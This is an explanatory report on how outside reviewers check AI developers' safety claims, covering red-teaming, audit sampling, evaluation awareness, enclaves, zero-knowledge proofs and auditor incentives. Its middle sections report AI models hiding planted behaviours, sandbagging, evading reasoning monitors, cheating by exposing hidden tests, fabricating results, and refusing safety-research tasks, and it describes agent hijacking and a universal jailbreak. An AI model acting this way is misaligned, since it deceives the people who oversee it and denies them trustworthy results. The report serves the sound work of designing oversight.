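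OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software on a user's behalf. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. A reviewer who tested each protection separately could easily have judged both flaws harmless. The attack could have let someone control the systems that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

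From May to August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute repeatedly attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. The institute's testers submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the flaws they found let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked in general, and they set off many alarms while developing it.

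OpenAI had given these testers details of the safeguards and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This helped them find more flaws in a few months, but it also means their success rate would overstate the danger from an ordinary attacker, whom OpenAI would probably have banned.

Safeguards that resist one kind of attack may fail against another. When the institute later tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, its experts found a single jailbreak that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A developer's statement that it has fixed such a flaw is also a safety disclosure, and checking it requires repeating the attack. The institute couldn't properly do this for GPT-5.5's final configuration.

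### Whether a company follows its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an assessment of whether the framework is good enough. A company could pass a compliance review by following a framework that allows dangerous releases. The result would still be useful to rivals, especially those whose own commitments depend on what competitors do.

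The reviewer first turns each commitment into something observable. If a company promises in its framework that a safety case will remain accurate after release, the reviewer could check whether the company has named two people to monitor the case, reviews the threats every quarter, and holds a meeting after each release. Some commitments are too vague to check this way. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which would be true whether or not it consulted anybody. The reviewer should report that such a commitment cannot be checked, rather than mark it as fulfilled.

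Suppose a developer states in its framework that no model will go to customers until the safety team has approved it. The table shows what tests, records and interviews could each add to a check of that claim.

| Evidence | What the reviewer looks for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and board minutes | A rule that requires approval | The company may ignore the rule |
| Reports and approval emails | An approval for every release | Staff may have written it afterwards |
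| Interviews and meetings | Whether the safety team felt free to refuse | Staff may be afraid to answer honestly |
| System logs | When customers first used each model | The company may have left some releases out |

The reviewer should request the list of releases from the engineers who run the servers, because the safety team may not know about every release. The reviewer should then pick some releases at random and compare the date each was approved with the date customers first used it. For example, the approval for one model may be dated 3 March, while the server logs show customers using it on 1 March. The safety lead says she approved it by phone on 28 February, but an engineer interviewed separately says a manager told him not to wait. The reviewer can then look for a phone record, a calendar entry or a message from that weekend. If the company says it consulted outside experts, the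 reviewer can also ask those experts.

Homewood and colleagues write that employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about the legal consequences of breaking confidentiality agreements. They also cite research in which groups acted dishonestly when their members shared the reward. This is a concern at AI companies, where a successful release may increase the value of employees' shares. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and whistleblower protections can help. Reading more staff messages may not help, because employees who expect a reviewer to read them may move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

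Few reviewers have expertise in both AI models and compliance reviews. Organisations like METR understand AI models but had no experience of compliance reviews when Homewood and colleagues wrote, while large accounting firms had that experience but lacked expertise in AI models. For a more ambitious review, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two kinds of organisation and repeating the review every 12 months.

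### What a clean sample of records shows

A reviewer can rarely read every record, but a random sample can put a limit on how common violations are. Suppose a developer says its staff investigate every alarm from a monitoring system within a day, and it has 20,000 alarms on record. The reviewer draws 300 at random and finds that staff investigated all of them on time.

If staff had handled 1% of all alarms late, the chance of drawing 300 records without a single late one would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that staff handled fewer than about 1% of alarms late. For any large sample without violations, dividing 3 by the number of records gives a good estimate of this limit.

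A rate just below 1% would still mean almost 200 late investigations. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be 20, and the sample of 300 would miss all of them about 74% of the time. The reviewer would need about 3,000 clean records to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Where a single missed alarm could be disastrous, it makes sense to also examine the riskiest records, such as alarms from weekends or the days before a launch. These extra records can reveal violations, but the reviewer can't include them when calculating the overall rate because they weren't chosen at random.

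The calculation fails if the developer picks the records. Suppose staff investigated 1,000 of the 20,000 alarms late. A random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of these, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in a million. But the developer could choose all 300 from the 19,000 alarms investigated on time, and the reviewer would conclude that the rate of late investigations was below 1% when it was 5%.

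An incomplete list, like the first set of transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, causes the same problem even if the developer is honest. A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking for a numbered list of all the records, comparing the total with another source, and only then choosing records at random. The reviewer also has to recognise violations in the records. A reviewer who spots half of them can claim only that the violation rate is below about 2%.

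### What a clean test result shows

A test can also miss a flaw. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to deceive its users. Among 100 such models, ten would have the flaw. A test that catches 60% of flaws would find six of the ten and miss four. If it never raises a false alarm, 94 models would pass, including the four flawed ones. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 4%.

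If the test catches only 20% of flaws, 98 models pass and eight of them are flawed. A clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 8%, so the reviewer has learned very little. In both cases the developer could truthfully announce that an independent test had found no evidence of deception. Readers can't interpret that announcement unless they know what share of flaws the test catches.

Researchers can estimate this by planting flaws in models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts. If these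 rates applied to the example above, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would be 6.7% with ordinary chat and 4.5% with the better tool.

These figures are only a rough guide to real reviews. The investigator was told that every model was hiding something, so the experiment couldn't show how often it would flag a sound model. But the investigator was a small AI model with a limited budget, and human experts with several months might find more. Success also varied with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. The tool gave little or no advantage on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against disclosing it. A reviewer of a commercial model doesn't know which kind of planted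 behaviour its flaws would resemble.

In *AuditBench*, the investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts, though tools that read or altered the models' internal calculations helped with some of the easier models. Some tools gave useful evidence that the investigator failed to use or couldn't separate from noise. So access to a model's internals may not make a review more reliable until reviewers have better ways to use it.

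A second test with different weaknesses can help. One tool in the experiment gave the investigator transcripts of simulated conversations. It performed slightly worse than ordinary chat overall, but the investigator identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts with it, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. If two tests each catch 60% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, two clean results would lower the chance of a flaw from the original 10% to less than 2%. If both tests miss the same flaws, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at about 4%.

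### Models that recognise tests

A detection rate measured on planted flaws may be too optimistic for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 openly available models. Internal signs of awareness remained after the researchers rewrote the prompts, which suggests that the models weren't just reacting to the format of a test. They could also change these signs by altering the models' internal calculations.

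Reviewers could use such interventions to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether it starts to misbehave. But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) warns that total awareness is a poor target, because its effect depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking. In that study, models that believed their capabilities were being tested were more likely to comply with a request. A model that thinks the test is about safety might refuse the same request. The paper recommends that evaluators report these beliefs separately.

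Refusals can also make a result hard to interpret. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. A refused task gives no evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged it, and frequent refusals could slow safety research even without sabotage.

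A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Reviewers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. For METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. The system also caught many cases of cheating.

But OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for the later GPT-6 Astra that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it didn't like. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its reasoning monitors when told to, but was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The second finding is reassuring only if Astra behaved normally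 during the tests.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR couldn't get a reliable estimate despite having unusually good access. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, its raw reasoning, a guide to the harness, and answers to questions about internal matters.

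The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it found a way to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
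| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems but leaves too little evidence. Testing such a capable model requires long tasks, and only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). The discarded attempts included all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

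The choice greatly affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The estimate of more than 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion may well be right, but it relied on OpenAI's own results from other tests as well as the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on nonpublic information. METR said that OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

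OpenAI also admitted in its system card that the model had cheated and fabricated research results, according to R&D World. OpenAI and METR therefore agreed about the behaviour, though neither could use it to measure the model's ability reliably. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such problems, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour.

METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. This reasoning is plausible, but it means that a clean result could be either reassuring or worrying. To tell which, a reviewer would need the kind of evidence about training that Apollo asks for. A drop in cheating would be encouraging if the developer had fixed a faulty task that rewarded it, but if the developer had only penalised the cheating that its monitors caught, the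 model might have learned to avoid the monitors. METR said that a traditional test before release can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

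## Checking claims with cryptography and secure hardware

To assess GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to see material that OpenAI keeps secret, and readers had to trust METR's account of what it saw. For some narrower claims, a developer can use cryptography to avoid both problems. It can prove that a particular model got a particular score without showing anybody the model, and the reviewer can keep the questions secret too. A rival can then check the result without trusting the developer or the reviewer, though with the methods that need the least computation, it has to trust a chip manufacturer instead.

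### Commitments and tamper-evident logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

A developer can commit to a model by publishing the hash of its weights. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but anyone who later receives a file of weights can hash it and check whether it matches. A reviewer can commit to a pass mark in the same way, but short secrets can be guessed. If the reviewer publishes the hash of "the pass mark is 4", the developer can hash that sentence with every number from 0 to 1,000 until one matches. The reviewer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the sentence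 before hashing it.

Hashes can also protect a company's records. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If somebody changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. Correcting entry 41 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log. A reviewer who receives the latest hash every evening can later tell whether staff recorded an approval before a release or added it afterwards with an earlier date.

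For long logs, a company can build a Merkle tree by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until one root hash is left. The company can then prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by revealing that entry and 20 hashes, while keeping the other entries secret. But the tree can't show whether an event was left out of the log or whether an entry was false when it was recorded. A company could also show different logs to different reviewers, who would notice only if they compared their latest root hashes.

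### Enclaves and remote attestation

A commitment shows that a model hasn't changed, but someone still has to run it to learn how it behaves. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds unique secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. Anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates identifying the public keys that belong to genuine chips. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key that encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.

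In remote attestation, the chip hashes the enclave's software as it loads and signs the result. An outsider can compare this hash with the one they expect. The comparison is useful only if the outsider knows which software produces that hash, so its developers publish source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical copy. The outsider also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the signed message, which prevents anyone from reusing an old message.

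The software could still leak data if it is badly or dishonestly written. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one manufacturer's enclaves, attestation proves what code the computer loaded but not that the code is correct. Outsiders therefore have to inspect the program to check, for example, that nobody can log in remotely and change it.

### A secret test of a secret model

Suppose a developer claims that version 4.1 of its model refuses at least 99% of requests for help with cybercrime, and a reviewer has 1,000 secret requests to test it with. The steps below are based on the protocol in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), with commitments added at the start.

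1. The developer publishes the hash of version 4.1's weights, M, in a public tamper-evident log.
2. The reviewer puts the requests, the scoring program, the pass mark and a long random number in one file and publishes its hash, T.
3. One of them starts an enclave with open-source software. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, and the chip signs an attestation that covers the software and the public key.
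4. The developer and the reviewer each check the attestation. They then encrypt their files so that only this enclave can open them, and upload them.
5. The enclave hashes both files, runs the test and releases only the total score. It also releases a signed statement, such as "model M refused 994 of the 1,000 requests in test T", and then shuts down.
6. Anyone can check the signature and compare M and T with the log. If the developer had uploaded a safer model, or the reviewer had changed the requests, the hashes wouldn't match.
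7. Months later, the developer serves the model to customers from another enclave, which hashes the weights on loading and stops if the result isn't M. A customer checks the attestation before sending a prompt, and each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to M and the score.

The enclave releases only the total score because a scoring program written to steal the model could otherwise output its weights. A score from 0 to 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry at most about 10 bits of information, far too little to copy a model.

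The hash in step 7 should also cover the instructions, filters and other software around the model, so that customers can detect changes to them. The developer would then have to repeat the test after any change, even a corrected spelling mistake, but an automated test in an enclave is much easier to repeat than a review by visiting experts.

A developer that hosts the enclave can switch it off to stop a test that seems to be going badly. It could also test many versions and publicise only the best. Trask and colleagues cite research which found that one leading developer had tested 27 private variants on a public ranking site and then published the top scorer. If the enclave records the model and the test in the public log before each test begins, abandoned and unflattering runs stay visible.

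### What enclave tests cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service. They tested the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (weights), using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Their enclave had little memory and couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models, so they compressed the model. The table compares this setup with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

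| | In the enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using the GPU. Doing without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave then roughly doubled it. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 includes only the first increase. The compressed model also gave noticeably fewer correct answers. The protocol can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two behave alike, so a score for the copy is weak evidence about the original.

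Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which removes most of this slowdown. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that models on its Blackwell chips run at up to 98% of their normal speed with the protection switched on, and that up to eight GPUs can work together this way. The 98% figure is a best case from the company that sells the chips, but a much larger slowdown would still be acceptable for a test.

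In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google had used a GPU enclave to test one of its commercial models. Three reviewers (AVERI, the benchmarking group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute) ran prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, without showing Google the prompts or seeing the model's weights. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of test data.

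Secret prompts are valuable because they keep test data out of a model's training. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A promise not to keep the prompts can't rule out an accidental leak into later training. Most of the team that wrote the paper works for Google or OpenMined, which makes the pilot's software, so an independent team should repeat the work before others rely on it.

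### When the developer owns the hardware

Enclaves were designed to protect a customer's data from a cloud company that has little reason to attack the enclave. In a safety test, the computer's owner can have a much stronger motive. A developer hosting the enclave might want to read the test questions or forge the score, and a reviewer hosting it might want to steal the model.

Published attacks show that this risk is real. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), researchers disclosed two practical attacks in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from its enclaves. Fixing the underlying weakness requires a hardware change. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestations from one generation of AMD's server chips. Anyone with such a secret could sign an attestation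 for a test that never took place.

*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in closely guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, but guards offer little protection against the company that employs them, which is the concern here. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service that hosted the test. Trask and colleagues say that the guarantee holds if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude, but the 2025 attacks suggest that a host with physical access might not need the manufacturer's help. There is no sign that Google tampered with anything, and it had little to gain from cheating in a pilot, but a developer whose release depended on the score would have more reason to cheat.

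A neutral host would reduce the risk, if the developer is willing to put its weights on someone else's machines. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the test on chips from different manufacturers, so that a developer would have to break every type of chip to forge matching scores. However, this would put the model and questions in several kinds of enclave, and a thief could steal them by breaking any one.

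### Zero-knowledge proofs

The developer can run the model on its own computers and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gave a certain answer. Anyone can check this mathematical proof, usually in seconds, without seeing the weights or having to trust a chip.

The basic method uses school algebra. Suppose the calculation consists of n multiplications, a₁ × b₁ = c₁ and so on up to aₙ × bₙ = cₙ. The developer finds a polynomial A that equals a₁ at x = 1, a₂ at x = 2 and so on, and does the same for B and C. If every multiplication is correct, A(x)B(x) − C(x) is zero at x = 1, 2, …, n, so it equals (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − n) times another polynomial, H(x). If any multiplication is wrong, no such H exists.

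The checker chooses a random x only after the developer has committed to A, B, C and H, then asks for their four values at x. If the developer cheated, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials that can agree at fewer than 2n points. For a million multiplications and 2⁶⁴ possible values of x, the chance of a false calculation passing is less than one in nine trillion. Similar checks confirm that the result of each step is used in the next, and random terms in the polynomials keep the disclosed values from revealing the weights.

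*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of such proofs for test scores. The researchers' software converted a model into equations and proved separately that the model had produced each answer to a public test. It then bundled the proofs with the hash of the weights, so that anyone could recalculate the score. They tried it on models ranging from simple regressions and image classifiers to a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters. Proving one token from the language model took 46 minutes, and checking the proof took less than three seconds. At that rate, proving a 100-token answer would take more than three days unless several machines shared the work.

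To save time, the developer could answer customers immediately and prove only the answers they challenge. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 100 answers and customers challenged 1% of all answers at random, they would have about a 63% chance of challenging at least one of the 100. A challenge exposes the substitution only if the committed model would have answered differently, because a later proof shows that the committed model can give the answer, not that the developer used it at the time.

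### How fast proving has become

Proving is now much faster. The table adds the 2024 result to recent figures compiled in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The measurements come from different hardware and security settings, so only large differences are meaningful.

| System | Parameters | What the developer proves | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | One token | 46 minutes |
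| DeepProve | 124 million | A whole generated text | 0.34–0.47 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion | One step of fine-tuning (further training) | 2–4 minutes |
| Attestable | 31 billion | Generated text | 0.02 seconds per token |

At zkLLM's speed, proving the answers to 1,000 long multiple-choice questions would take one GPU about nine days, or 20 GPUs about 11 hours. That is practical for occasionally testing a medium-sized model, but not for everyday use. *zkComposer* (2026) measured a system that took 147.7 seconds to prove a response the model had generated in under a tenth of a second.

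Proving is slow for several reasons, and Xia and colleagues found that no single reason is the main one in every system. The developer has to convert an AI model's fast, approximate arithmetic into exact arithmetic, often on very large numbers, and the proof has to account for every intermediate value. In one system, proving a single fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it could run on one GPU only because the software processed one layer at a time.

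Larger models don't always take proportionally longer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a method for checking a trained model on inputs that an auditor chooses. For the parts of the calculation that the proof covered, a model with 104 times as many parameters took only 8.3 times as long (130.6 seconds instead of 15.7). But the largest model in that test had 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger.

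Developers can save much more time if customers accept a weaker check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only those along one path through the model. The full proof used for comparison took 388 seconds. But the faster proof was about 18 times as large, and it has to include the weights along that path, which reveals a small part of the model.

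Attestable's reported speed would be high enough for ordinary chat, but the figure comes from a company's blog post that nobody has peer-reviewed. If independent tests confirm it, many forecasts will look too cautious. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) classed zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as roughly 5 to 10 years from readiness and found that none of the four vendors he examined sold them.

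### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof establishes that a particular calculation on a particular model gave a particular result, but not that the test measures safety. Keeping the test secret makes that harder to judge because outsiders can't see the questions. In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so at least one body besides the auditor has examined it. A developer could also train a model specifically to pass the test and then serve that same model to everyone. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would pass every cryptographic check.

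An enclave that releases only a score also hides evidence that a human reviewer would want. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by examining individual attempts, and reviewers look for sandbagging and evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning. The scoring program can search for problems the reviewer anticipated, but nobody can investigate anything unexpected in a transcript the enclave has deleted.

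A proof about model M covers only M, so the developer could submit M for testing while its staff used a more dangerous model internally. To rule this out, reviewers would need to account for all of the company's computing power, as the highest AI Assurance Levels require. Brundage and colleagues think proofs of training could eventually help by limiting how large a hidden model could be. A proof of training might show that the developer used the data and rewards it declared, but experts would still have to decide whether those rewards encouraged deception.

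### What is already in use

Companies already sell the enclave technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a list of the model, software and instruction versions it has approved. A customer of such a service can carry out much of step 7. Anthropic has published a design for a similar service. These products mainly protect customers' data and developers' weights, and don't link a model's answers to an independent safety score.

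The complete protocol, from the commitment through to the customer, exists only as a prototype. Google's pilot covered the secret test on a commercial model. Ansari reviewed 20 techniques for monitoring and controlling models in use and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. But he judged them ready for use only where the company running the model cooperates, and he found none adequate against a company with the resources of a state.

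## Who pays the reviewers and who oversees them

Cryptography can't replace a reviewer's judgement of whether a safety case is convincing. Outsiders have more reason to rely on that judgement if the reviewer loses nothing by reporting bad news. Most reviewers of AI developers could lose money, future work or access to the next model by doing so.

### How a reviewer's judgement can bend

The most obvious conflict of interest is a fee from the company under review. Suppose a developer pays a reviewer $500,000 a year and normally keeps the same reviewer for five years. A harsh report in the first year puts $2 million of later work at risk, even if the contract guarantees the first year's fee regardless of the findings. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many reviewers are small organisations, which makes them more dependent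 on any one client.

A company that chooses its own reviewer can get a lenient result even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes are unrelated. A company that hires one at random has a 20% chance of a wrong approval. If it can sound out all five before hiring, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one who will approve. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

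Other business tied to the developer can influence a reviewer more than the review fee does. A consulting firm that earns $1 million from reviewing a developer and $50 million from helping clients use its products has little reason to risk the larger sum with a critical review.

Individual reviewers have conflicts of interest too. Koivula and Tlaie note that some qualified reviewers come from AI companies and may hold shares they can't yet sell. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if an unfavorable report cut the share price by a tenth. A reviewer may also hope for a job at the company later, which is why Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between reviewing and company jobs, in either direction.

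A reviewer may become biased just by working closely with a developer. Psychologists have suggested that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, embedded evaluators are especially prone to this bias, because they work for months beside the people whose decisions they assess.

Refusing payment removes only some of these pressures. A non-profit whose work depends on access to unreleased models has a lot to lose if a developer withdraws that access. For example, concern about future invitations influenced METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face breach.

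### The Gujarat experiment

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide strong evidence that these incentives matter and that people can change them. Starting in 1996, a court-ordered scheme required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and then reported to the plant and the regulator.

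The scheme barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, and some auditors sold reports for as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

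Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. They left about half under the old system and made four changes for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
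- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never competed for these audits. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed the same.

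Near the end, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| | Old system | New system |
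|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

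About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and air pollution showed no clear change. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

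The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which the regulator had done to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though two patterns give some indication. The pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends when accuracy pay began. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a recent back-check on one of their plants.

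### What could carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest of the four changes to copy. But the money in Gujarat was raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether plants would willingly pay into a pool.

Random assignment is harder in a small field. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do much the same work. If only two organisations can competently test whether a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, a random draw between them adds little, and the developer may already know both teams well. Random assignment would also move reviewers between rivals more often, making developers more worried about leaks. Even without a lottery, an outside body could still choose the reviewer, which would prevent the company from choosing a lenient reviewer or dismissing a critical one.

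Back-checks may suit AI models better than factories, because a factory's emissions change from day to day while a saved copy of a model stays the same. A second team could therefore repeat a fifth of the tests under identical conditions. Government institutes could do this without competing for the original work. Back-checks would be much less useful for judgements such as METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration at Anthropic was due to AI, because nobody could measure the true figure.

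Paying reviewers for accuracy has the same limitation and could do harm. A reviewer who finds a flaw that the back-checkers miss would look inaccurate and earn less. Reviewers might then run only the obvious tests, which the back-checkers would also run. Paying for accuracy makes sense for routine measurements but not for a search for unknown dangers.

According to Duflo and colleagues, the parts of the experiment also depend on each other. If the plant still chooses the auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could undermine a generous central fee by paying the auditor on the side. So an AI fund that pays reviewers but lets developers pick them would copy the cheapest part of the experiment and might get little of the benefit.

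### Arthur Andersen and the audit of auditors

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it also audited. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

In 2002, the US Congress put the auditors of public companies under a new private non-profit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may perform these audits, and it investigates and fines auditors. New rules also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

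Companies still pay their auditors after these reforms. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when bond issuers pay for their own ratings.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar board for AI. It would be a non-profit whose standards would need final government approval, and it could withdraw a reviewer's accreditation. Until the board exists, they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the reviewers are.

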